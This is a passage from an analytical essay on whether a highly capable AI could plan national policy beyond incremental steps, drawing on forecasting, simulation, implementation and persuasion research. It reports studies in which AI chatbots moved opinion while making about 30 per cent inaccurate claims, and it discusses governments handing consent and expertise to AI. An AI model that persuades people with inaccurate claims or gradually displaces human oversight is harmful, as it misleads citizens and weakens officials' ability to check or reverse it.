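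A recent AI system combines small steps with optimisation, which Bendor had found to be common. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes Discovery Loop, which looks for tighter ways to pack circles into a space. It keeps one program as its "champion". A language model proposes a change to that program, the computer runs the new version, and a separate program checks the result. If the new version does better, it replaces the champion. This is close to the choice in Bendor's 1995 model between a status quo and one alternative per period.

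The first champion already used both approaches. It started from many different arrangements of circles and improved each by small adjustments, but it used linear programming to calculate the best circle sizes for a given arrangement. Starting from that champion, Discovery Loop broke ten published records for $28.

The language model's intelligence affects which changes the system tries. An unguided search alters a program at random and discards nearly every result. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an AI agent predicts why a change should help, then studies the cases where it failed. It produced a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a language model. FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, needed 2,000,000 programs for one mathematical construction. The two systems worked on different problems, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but a searcher that understands its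 failures needs fewer attempts.

Greater intelligence may therefore make an agent better at incremental search without making it abandon small steps. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the success rate of writing a complex algorithm in one attempt is extremely low, and test results guide the search. An AI that had to muddle through could still do it much better than a ministry by choosing its trials well and learning more from each.

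Policy lacks some of the conditions these systems need. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), the method requires solutions that a computer can run safely and score automatically with a reliable measure. A packing program takes little time to test, and a failed version harms nobody. If each of *The Little Scientist*'s 2,100 calls had required a one-year trial in a town, the search would have taken 2,100 years, or 21 years with a hundred towns at once. An AI could do most of its searching in a simulation of the country and save real trials for the few most promising changes, but its success would then depend on how well the simulation predicted what people would do.

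## How far the effects of policies can be predicted

A planner that searches for policies in a simulation, or prefers a distant policy to a familiar one, has to judge policies that nobody has tried. The accuracy it needs depends on how much the policies differ in value.

### The best-looking of 100 policies

Suppose an energy planner has 100 untried policies to choose from. Their true values average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The planner sees only estimates. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of *s*, and the planner picks the policy with the highest one. If values and errors both follow bell curves, then on average

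true value of the chosen policy = 2.5 ÷ √(1 + *s*²)

estimated value of the chosen policy = 2.5 × √(1 + *s*²)

The 2.5 is the average value of the largest of 100 random draws from a standard bell curve. The table's last column shows the result if the planner first tests the ten policies that look best, in trials that reveal their true values exactly, and keeps the best one.

| Size of error (*s*) | What the planner expects | What it gets | What it gets after ten trials |
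|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

With an error *s* of 3, the optimizer's curse means that the planner gets a tenth of what it expects. It can correct its expectations by dividing each estimate by 1 + *s*². If all the errors are equally large, this doesn't change the ranking, so the planner still makes the same choice.

The correction does change the choice when the planner knows less about distant policies than about familiar ones. Suppose a familiar policy has an estimated value of 1.2 with an error of 0.5, and a distant one has an estimated value of 4 with an error of 3. The corrected values are about 1 and 0.4, so the planner should choose the familiar policy, as Lindblom advised. If a better forecaster reduces the error on the distant policy to 1 and the estimate stays at 4, its corrected value rises to 2 and the planner should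 choose it instead.

Improving the estimates also helps more than adding policies to the list. A planner who estimates ten policies perfectly gets 1.5 on average. A planner with an error of 3 would have to compare about a million policies to do as well.

Trials add 1.2 to the result when the forecasting error is 3, but only 0.6 when it is 1. Better forecasting therefore reduces the benefit of trials but doesn't eliminate it. A planner that can't run trials, because the policy can't be divided or reversed, is limited to the results in the third column.

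### Predicting what will happen to one family

Much of the research on social prediction concerns individual people. The best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, used a survey that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Hundreds of researchers received data collected up to the time the child was nine and competed to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020.

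The entries predicted poorly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody. A score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller than from guessing the average. The best entries also did only modestly better than a simple regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

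The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure was usually little better than a very simple one.

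The best-looking of thousands of models will tend to look better than it is, just like the best-looking of 100 policies. Cantrell and colleagues therefore chose each winning model using one part of the data and scored it on another. They used standard machine-learning methods and data on only about 2,100 families, so language models or larger samples might predict better.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested whether more data would improve predictions. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They could use a survey of 1,382 people, and some later got access to government registers covering about six million. The best model based on the registers identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of its positive predictions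 were correct. The best survey model identified 66 per cent, and 91 per cent of its positive predictions were correct. Births were more common in the survey sample, which explains part of the difference, but the survey model also did better when both models made predictions for the same people.

The survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A simple model that used only their answers to that question did at least as well as about six in ten of the survey entries. The registers recorded incomes, addresses and family ties for the entire country, but not whether people intended to have children.

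Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy. Even a model with all other relevant information would have identified 83 to 99 per cent of the people in the survey who had a child, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best actual models were still well short of this limit.

This research is less discouraging for a ministry than it seems, because a ministry seldom needs to know what one family will do. Suppose each of 100,000 households has a 20 per cent chance of buying a heat pump under a new subsidy. Nobody can predict which households will buy one, but the total will be within about 250 of 20,000 in 19 cases out of 20. But if a shortage of installers makes the true chance 15 per cent, the forecast will be too high by about 5,000, and the percentage error would be no smaller with more households. A policy forecaster therefore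 mainly has to predict how the policy will change the average.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments measure that kind of change directly, so they are a better test, and people predict their results reasonably well. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results on an online platform. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

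Language models can match such forecasts. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulated the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The differences between its simulated groups correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. This also held for studies made public after the model's training data ended. In a second set, made up of very large studies that each tested many treatments, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

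Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4's forecasts were also about twice the size of the real effects. A planner could still use such forecasts to rank policies, but not to decide whether the best one is worth its cost. If a programme costs £60 per person and the forecast benefit is £100, the planner would approve it, although the real benefit is £50.

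Survey experiments mostly measure what people say. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) instead tested language models on 276 experiments on behaviour in ordinary settings, and they predicted the results with 78 per cent accuracy. Predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known published economics literature, so some of the results might have been in the models' training data.

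Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took more precautions against this. The models read the plans that researchers had registered for their experiments and predicted the size of each effect without access to the internet. Vivalt used only results that first appeared after each model's training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be less than one point.

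Most of the real effects were small too, so the error has to be compared with that of simple alternatives. The table makes this comparison for papers released since May 2026, after Vivalt removed the error caused by random noise in the experiments.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect at all | 0.0383 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0145 |

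GPT-6 Astra's error is a little under half that of guessing the average, so its predictions account for roughly 55 per cent of the real variation in effects. In the example of the 100 policies, this corresponds to an error of about 0.9, which would get a planner about 1.9 out of a possible 2.5. The comparison is loose, because the experiments tested treatments for different purposes, not rival answers to one problem. But it puts current AI much closer to the second row of the earlier table than to the third.

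The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave a range that should have contained the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models the actual share was between 75 and 83 per cent, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. A planner with similarly accurate estimates could tell which forecasts to distrust and where a trial would be most informative. It might also try out a policy with a modest expected effect but a small chance of a large one. When Vivalt picked the top tenth of effects by the upper end of the range instead of by the average forecast, between a fifth and two fifths of the picks changed.

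These results weaken Lindblom's claim that past steps are the best guide. In a set of development programmes that Vivalt had collected earlier, predicting each study from other studies of the same kind of programme gave a median error of 0.093. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053, but on a different set, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The model had also learned from a vast record of past research. Still, a forecaster that can draw on all remotely relevant evidence may not need a close precedent.

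This evidence has two limits as a guide to policy. The models drafted 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but only 1,459 had a usable, closely matching result, and well-described studies may be the easiest to predict. Nearly all of the studies were also randomised trials, which change something for some people and leave the rest of society as it was. Training 500 people to install heat pumps in a trial may raise their earnings by 10 per cent, but installers' wages may fall if the government trains 50,000. In that case, even a perfect forecast of the trial would poorly predict the effects of the national programme.

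### Forecasting tournaments

When Kapoor and Narayanan made their prediction about political forecasting in 2025, the evidence supported it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025.

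The professionals' lead over the AI systems fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer, which is statistically a tie. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

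Strictly speaking, a tie is consistent with the prediction, and the Cup ranks individual entrants rather than teams. But AI closed nearly the whole gap in about a year, so the prediction will probably fail soon. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks language models are close to the best people on political questions (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete.

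Tournament questions differ from policy questions in several ways. A typical one is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March. The answer is known within months, and there is usually a record of similar events. A forecaster can also be right without knowing why. Someone who correctly predicts that emissions will fall by 3 per cent next year doesn't need to know how much of the fall is due to the carbon price, or what doubling the price would do.

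A planner who compares ten energy policies needs ten conditional forecasts. The government will adopt at most one of the policies, so at least nine of the forecasts can never be checked. The adopted policy may take decades to judge, and *The Limits of Policy Analytics* (Longo and Dobell, 2018) points out that people can often observe a policy's effects only indirectly. Forecasters, human or artificial, improve by comparing their forecasts with results, and large untried policies give them few results to compare.

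Success on familiar questions may also be a poor guide to success on new ones. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested models that predict behaviour from written descriptions of psychological tasks. The models often relied on accidental patterns, and under new conditions their predictions could be wildly wrong or even reverse the true relationship. The usual checks did not reveal the problem. The result doesn't show that every language model fails this way, and the registered experiments were new to Vivalt's models too. But most of those experiments were variations on things economists often study, and nobody has a comparable record for replacing a country's energy supply.

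### Taxes designed in a simulation

One way to get more feedback is to try policies on simulated people. The AI Economist, a system that Stephan Zheng and colleagues described in 2022, did this for income tax. Its taxpayers were software agents in a small grid world that gathered and traded wood and stone and built houses to earn money. They differed in skill, and each learned by trial and error how best to balance its own income against effort. A planner, also a learning program, adjusted the tax rates to improve a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity.

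The agents and the planner learned at the same time, so the planner had to set taxes for agents who were adapting to them. Some agents learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. According to Mökander and Schroeder, the system still found taxes that produced higher social welfare than standard alternatives, without rules hand-written for the problem.

The result shows that a program can design a good tax for a simulated world that it can run millions of times. But the agents could respond only in ways the designers had allowed. They couldn't emigrate, hire an accountant, turn themselves into a company, work for cash or vote against the government. The designers also supplied the measure of welfare, so the program didn't discover what a real society wants.

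A standard formula shows how much can depend on one fact about behaviour. Suppose a government taxes all income at a rate *t*, and that reported income is proportional to (1 − *t*)^*e*, where a larger *e* means that people respond more strongly to tax. Revenue is then proportional to *t*(1 − *t*)^*e*, and the rate that raises the most is

*t* = 1/(1 + *e*)

The tax rate that raises the most revenue depends on *e*, which measures how strongly taxable income responds to the tax rate. That rate is 80 per cent if *e* is 0.25 and 50 per cent if *e* is 1. A government that sets 80 per cent when *e* is really 1 collects 36 per cent less than it could. Any computer can calculate the rate from *e*, but researchers have to estimate *e* from the behaviour of real taxpayers, and it may differ between a country with many loopholes and one with few.

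Language models can simulate thousands of different citizens, and these more lifelike simulations might help predict a policy's effects, but giving realistic answers does not guarantee responding realistically to a policy. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes. The language models predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as simple statistical models fitted to the data, but their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the statistical models.

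Choosing the instructions that produced the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate. The models were least accurate about what people did. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action, at 0.11. In one model's simulated population the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model reasoned through a psychological theory first. The models were small and already dated, so newer ones may do better. But *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal.

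The AI in Mökander and Schroeder's thought experiment would learn from real taxpayers. They argue that this would avoid the usual worry that results from one place don't carry over to another, because the AI would experiment on the same people it was making policy for. The AI would need digital records of all financial transactions in one national system, which even Sweden doesn't have.

They also object that an AI that learns how to shape taxpayers' preferences is changing what citizens want, not just finding the means to an end they have chosen. A practical difficulty is that taxpayers who know that rates change constantly will behave differently from those who expect them to last. If the AI lowers the tax on selling shares for three months, people will rush to sell, and the AI will learn little about the effect of a permanent cut.

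### Missing data

Policy forecasts go wrong because data are missing, small disturbances grow, and people change their behaviour in response to the plan. Of these problems, AI can help most with missing data.

Sometimes the information exists in a form that earlier methods couldn't use. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) used short essays that British 11-year-olds had written about their hopes for the future. Together with genetic data and teachers' assessments, the essays explained 38 per cent of the differences in how far the children later went in education. A conventional model similar to the simple one in the Fragile Families Challenge did about as poorly as that one had. Poor results with ordinary survey data therefore do not show that life is inherently that unpredictable.

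Records of past experiments also help with prediction. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) took an existing language model and trained it on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. For studies outside its training data, the new model's predicted distributions of answers were 26 per cent closer to the real ones than the original model's.

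However, more of the same data may add little. The best Dutch register model had data on four million people to learn from, but it hardly improved after the first 100,000. Improving it further would have required a different kind of information, such as people's intentions, which someone has to ask them about. People may have reasons to answer falsely. For example, a household that hopes for a subsidy might falsely claim that it would never buy a heat pump without one.

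### Disturbances that grow

Some of the events a planner needs to know about have not happened yet. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge partly to the long gap between data collection and the outcomes, which left many random shocks unobserved. While a child grows from nine to 15, a parent may fall ill or a parent's employer may close. A survey taken when the child was nine could not have recorded these events, although a better survey might have shown which families were most exposed to them.

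When small shocks keep growing, as in Barak and Edelman's comparison with the weather, even much better measurements extend a forecast only a little. AI can therefore do less about this source of error than about missing data.

A planner can prepare for such events without knowing when they will happen. If one winter in ten is severe, a grid that lasts 30 years has a 96 per cent chance of going through at least one, and the planner can work out how much reserve capacity to build. Superhuman analysis would help to find plans that work tolerably under thousands of possible futures. Such a plan might be very detailed, but it would also leave room for correction, much as an incrementalist would want.

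### People who respond to the plan

Longo and Dobell recall that in 1973 *Business Week* looked forward to "a mathematical supertool" that would tell economists the best timing and size of each policy. The tool was optimal control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer rockets. But people, unlike rockets, can anticipate a policy and change their behavior in response. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the statistical relationships in economic models reflect how people behave under existing policies, and may change when the policy does. For example, if firms and workers expect higher inflation, they will build it into prices and wages, and a government can no longer count on inflation to reduce unemployment.

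In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that optimal control was the wrong tool for economic planning even when everyone agreed on the goal. In one of their examples, the best result is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain and the government saves the cost of dams. But people can foresee that if enough of them build, the government will protect them, so they build. Even a planner with perfect foresight could not prevent this merely by choosing the best action at each stage. The planner would need a way to commit itself, such as a law against building there.

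People's reactions can sometimes be predicted, though. Suppose a traffic office forecasts the share of drivers who will take the northern road. If it publishes a forecast of *p*, some drivers avoid the predicted jam, and the actual share is 0.9 − 0.8*p*. A forecast of 90 per cent produces a share of only 18 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent produces a share of 50 per cent, so it remains true after everyone has read it. Herbert Simon showed in a 1954 article on election forecasts that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. An AI could find it easily once it knew how drivers react, but it would probably have to learn this by trial and error, publishing some forecasts and watching the roads.

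People who are trying to defeat a plan are harder to predict. The drivers have no interest in proving the traffic office's predictions wrong, but a tax adviser looks for whatever the tax designer missed, possibly with an equally capable AI. People can also mislead a planner in advance. If a landowner expects the planner to estimate the lowest price she would accept for a power line, she has a reason to turn down reasonable offers for years beforehand, so that her past decisions make that price look higher than it is.

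## Whether consent limits a planner more than analysis does

The landowner could also refuse to sell. A planner that knew her exact price would still need her consent, and a national grid needs the consent of many people. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation*, first published in 1973, is the classic study of this difficulty and follows a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California.

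### Money, goodwill and very few jobs

In 1965 Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to pay for public works in places with high unemployment. EDA started with Oakland, which many people thought was likely to riot next. In 1966 it had $23 million for projects there and announced that they would produce 3,000 jobs. It meant the jobs mainly for the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. Wicker (1973), a retired estate agent who lived in Oakland, recalled in a review also called *Implementation* that the city had capable officials with detailed plans ready, and that EDA committed most of the money within months.

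One of the main projects was an aircraft maintenance hangar. The Port of Oakland, a local public body, would build it with federal money and lease it to World Airways, which would hire local unemployed people. Many of them needed training first. The training plan required approval from the airline, EDA, California's employment department and offices in two other federal departments. After nearly two years of negotiation, one of those federal departments vetoed it.

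The hangar project went little better. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost almost $5 million more than planned and asked EDA to pay the difference. EDA tried to use the request to win firmer hiring promises from World Airways. Early in 1969 EDA turned the Port down, and the airline replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. Nobody signed a contract for the architects' drawings until mid-1971.

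By Pressman and Wildavsky's account, the programme had created fewer than 100 jobs after six years, and few of those went to the people it was meant to help. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports that Oakland's mayor objected, writing to the *New York Times* that a shipping terminal and an industrial park had produced more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of them for minorities. Miernyk could not determine who was right, because the regular employment figures covered five counties rather than Oakland alone. But even if the mayor was right about the terminal, the training scheme had failed and the hangar was years late.

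Hardly anyone had opposed the EDA's programme in Oakland. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, points out that money was available, local people seemed favourable and there was little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky attribute the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character": officials had to obtain a long list of approvals and then keep them. Miernyk adds that the EDA's Washington staff apparently did not share the urgency of the young task force the agency had assigned to Oakland.

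### Seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, moments at which the programme could not go on until somebody decided something. Several parties had a say at many of these points, so the programme needed 70 clearances, each a separate agreement by one party. If every clearance has the same chance *p* of success, and none affects any other, then

chance that all *n* clearances succeed = *pⁿ*

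With *p* at 80 per cent and *n* at 70, the result is about 1.6 in ten million.

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 | Clearances needed to bring the overall chance below half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.000016% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

A planner persuasive enough to raise each party's chance of agreeing from 80 to 95 per cent would still fail 97 times in 100.

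This arithmetic overstates how often programmes fail. Plenty of federal programmes work, including some with long chains of approvals, even though Pressman and Wildavsky call it amazing in their subtitle that they work at all. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) re-examined the model and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. The figure of 70 agreements came from a close study of Oakland, but the 80 per cent chance of securing each one was only an illustration. The calculation therefore shows how quickly the odds of success fall as more agreements are needed, but it can't be used to estimate how likely any actual programme is to succeed.

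### Asking again

Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, applied the same probability theory with different assumptions. The original model assumes that a single refusal ends the programme, but officials usually revise a refused proposal and ask again. If each clearance allows three independent tries, the chance of getting it rises from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992. The chance of getting all 70 is then 0.992⁷⁰, or about 57 per cent, which is roughly 3.5 million times the chance with a single try at each.

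Besides persistence, Bowen considered three other tactics: packaging clearances together, starting a bandwagon, and cutting the policy down so that it needs fewer agreements. The numbers in the table are invented, apart from the 70 clearances.

| Tactic | Assumption | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 separate clearances at 80% | 0.000016% |
| Persistence | Up to three independent tries at each | 57% |
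| Packaging | Seven packages of ten, each at 80% | 21% |
| Bandwagon | The first five at 80%, the other 65 at 99% | 17% |
| Reduction | Only ten clearances remain, at 80% | 11% |

A package may well be harder to pass than a single item, since anyone who dislikes one part can object to the whole. But ten separate clearances, each with an 80 per cent chance, all succeed only 11 per cent of the time, so combining them into one package helps if the package has a better chance than that. Dropping parts of a plan to reduce the number of approvals has a more serious drawback. EDA could have avoided several approvals by dropping the training plan, but without training few of the long-term unemployed could have done the jobs.

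These figures all depend on how the parties' decisions are related. If the 20 per cent chance of refusal means that one party in five will never agree, three tries are no better than one, and the overall chance stays at 1.6 in ten million. Even if only 2 per cent of parties will never agree, persistence cannot raise the overall chance above 0.98⁷⁰, or 24 per cent. Refusals can also spread, because a bank that hears that another has pulled out of a project will look for the reason. An official who has said no in public may find it embarrassing to say yes later.

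One party's agreement can also make others more likely to agree. If every party copied the first, 70 clearances would be no harder to get than one, and the overall chance would be 80 per cent. Real cases fall between this and fully independent decisions. In Oakland, the links between decisions mostly made agreement harder, because the Port's request for more money reopened the argument with the airline about hiring.

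### What a cleverer planner could change

Analysis can help most here by finding a plan that needs fewer agreements. Pressman and Wildavsky thought EDA's approach was needlessly roundabout. It paid for buildings in the hope that an employer would later hire the right people, when it could have subsidized the wages of people employers had already hired. A wage subsidy would have needed no hangar or hiring plan, and an employer who hired nobody would have received nothing. It might have needed a new law, since Congress had set EDA up to fund public works and business loans, but that one law could have replaced dozens of later clearances.

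Pressman and Wildavsky didn't need superhuman intelligence to think of a route that needed fewer people's consent, although they had the benefit of hindsight. A very capable planner could search for such routes before it began. For example, it might compare thousands of layouts for an energy grid and choose one that costs 5 per cent more but crosses 12 landowners' fields instead of 70.

The order of the requests also matters. EDA's training plan went through nearly two years of talks before it was vetoed. A planner that could guess which department was most likely to refuse would have asked that department first and lost only a month. Where one party's agreement leads others to agree, the planner would start with that party, such as a respected lender.

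Bargaining is harder to do well, because each party can see how much the planner needs its agreement. Suppose a power line is worth £10 million more than it costs, and 69 of 70 landowners have signed. The last one can hold out for nearly the whole £10 million. If the planner has a second route that costs £1 million more, she can't get much more than £1 million, because the planner would use the other route instead. When World Airways threatened to leave the hangar project, it was like a landowner on the only route, because EDA had no other airline waiting. A planner can therefore improve its bargaining position by using better analysis to find an alternative. But analysis can't produce a deal if every route crosses the land of someone who wouldn't sell for any sum the project could pay. The project can then go ahead only if she changes her mind or the planner has the power to take the land.

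An AI could make new attempts with little effort, and drafting each request in a second instead of a week would help, but it would still have to wait for other people to answer. A planning committee, for example, would not meet more often. If each request takes a month and the planner asks one party at a time, 70 clearances with up to three tries each take 87 months on average, or more than seven years. Running ten separate streams of requests at once would cut this to about a year.

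### How far chatbots can move opinion

Researchers have tested how well AI persuades people much more thoroughly than how well it bargains with them. In the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes.

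The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The models did best when they packed the conversation with facts and figures, and this made them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of their checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The errors seem to have been a by-product, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that argued from information in the ordinary way. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A more capable AI also isn't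 automatically a much more persuasive one. Ten times as much computing in a model's basic training added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations in which the persuader was an AI, a member of the public, a professional canvasser or an elite debater. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

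The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. The debaters had typed about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI had replied almost at once with nearly 300. Its advantage therefore came largely from how much it could say, and that matters less to an official who receives a 200-page submission from every side.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A programme like the one in Oakland needs people to stay in agreement for years. An AI could talk to them again every month, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

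### From an opinion to a signature

A participant who moves a slider from 40 to 50 gives up nothing, whereas an official who signs a permit may have to defend it in court, and a legislator who votes for a power line may lose a seat. The closest evidence on decisions with such personal consequences comes from experiments where people had much less to lose. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI urge people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the study with professional canvassers, participants could donate from a £1 bonus, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per participant for charity than the canvassers did.

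In the petition experiments, however, facts and figures were the AI's most effective way to change opinions and its least effective way to get signatures. The additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not.

Much of the delay in Oakland came from people who supported the project but had other things to do. An AI that is good at getting sympathisers to act might have sped them up. It would have been less useful with World Airways, which objected to a clause that would have let EDA reclaim its money if too few unemployed people got jobs. That clause could have cost the airline a lot, and more facts about unemployment would not have changed that, though different terms might have.

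Firm loyalties also make people harder to persuade. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, well below the average effect on policy issues in the British experiments.

Unlike the chain of clearances, a legislature needs only a majority, which favours a persuasive AI. If 45 members of a 100-member chamber support a bill and 55 oppose it, the bill needs six converts. If the AI has a 5 per cent chance of converting each opponent, independently, the bill has a 6 per cent chance of passing. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance with each, the bill's chance rises to 48 per cent. A modest gain in persuasion can therefore decide a close vote, but it would hardly affect a programme that needs everybody's consent.

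But members of a legislature rarely decide independently. They follow their parties, trade votes on other bills and listen to donors and constituents. They have staff who can check claims, and opponents who can use chatbots too. The participants in these experiments were volunteers who answered surveys online, and they could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. An official who deals with the same AI every week, and finds that three in ten of its claims are wrong, will presumably stop listening to it. Nobody in these studies tried to persuade a minister, a regulator or a company's board about a decision that was theirs to make, so the results are weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed.

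### Removing the need to ask

A planner with enough authority doesn't have to persuade 70 parties. For about ten years before 1988, the US government closed hardly any large military bases, because members of Congress protected the ones in their own districts. Congress then let an independent commission draw up a list of closures, which would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Dozens of closures followed without members agreeing about each base, because they had agreed once to a procedure that took those separate decisions away from them.

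An energy planner could benefit in the same way if a legislature gave one agency the power to issue every permit for a new grid. A law with only a 30 per cent chance of passing would offer better odds than 70 separate clearances with a 98 per cent chance each, which would all succeed only 24 per cent of the time. The strongest reply to the view that the need for consent must keep a capable AI slow is that consent can be given for many decisions at once, and may be given to an AI.

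Governments are already moving a little in this direction. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), written by officials from several countries, describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that acts under a person who sets the goal and boundaries but does not direct each step. It also warns that these abilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. An institution can also delegate without deciding to. If a permit office approves whatever its AI recommends, its clearance is still required on paper, but the chance of a refusal is close to zero.

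König and Wenzelburger (2020), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, accept that algorithms can help choose the means to a goal that politicians have set. They argue that algorithms should not set the goals, because a learning system needs examples of right answers, and none exist on questions like abortion, where citizens hold incompatible beliefs. Democratic procedures let people accept decisions they disagree with, partly because they can try to reverse them later. A country would be unwise to hand such choices to a machine for these reasons, but it might still do so. König and Wenzelburger cite a 2019 survey in which about 30 per cent of people in Germany and the Netherlands could see smart machines replacing their politicians, though the answers may reflect annoyance with politicians more than trust in machines.

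Legal authority also covers only part of what a planner needs from other people. A statute could let an AI approve every permit and compel landowners to sell, but the AI would still have to find lenders willing to take the risk and electricians willing to do the work. EDA had money and legal powers in 1966, but neither could make an airline hire anyone. The legislature could repeal the statute after one bad winter, which would be a real check as long as the country still had officials who knew how to run the grid without the AI. That knowledge might be lost if the AI had gradually taken over their work.

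## Whether an AI that works by small steps is less dangerous

Each step in that gradual handover might look too minor for anyone to argue about. If the incrementalists are right, even a very capable AI has to proceed by trial and error through legislatures, agencies and firms. Whether that would make it weak, or at least safe, depends on how fast the steps come and who can see where they lead.

### How far small steps can go

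Lindblom replied to critics who thought small steps too timid that the speed of change is the size of each step times how often the steps come. A government that makes a one-unit change every month moves 120 units in ten years, while one that spends the decade winning a single 50-unit reform moves less than half as far.

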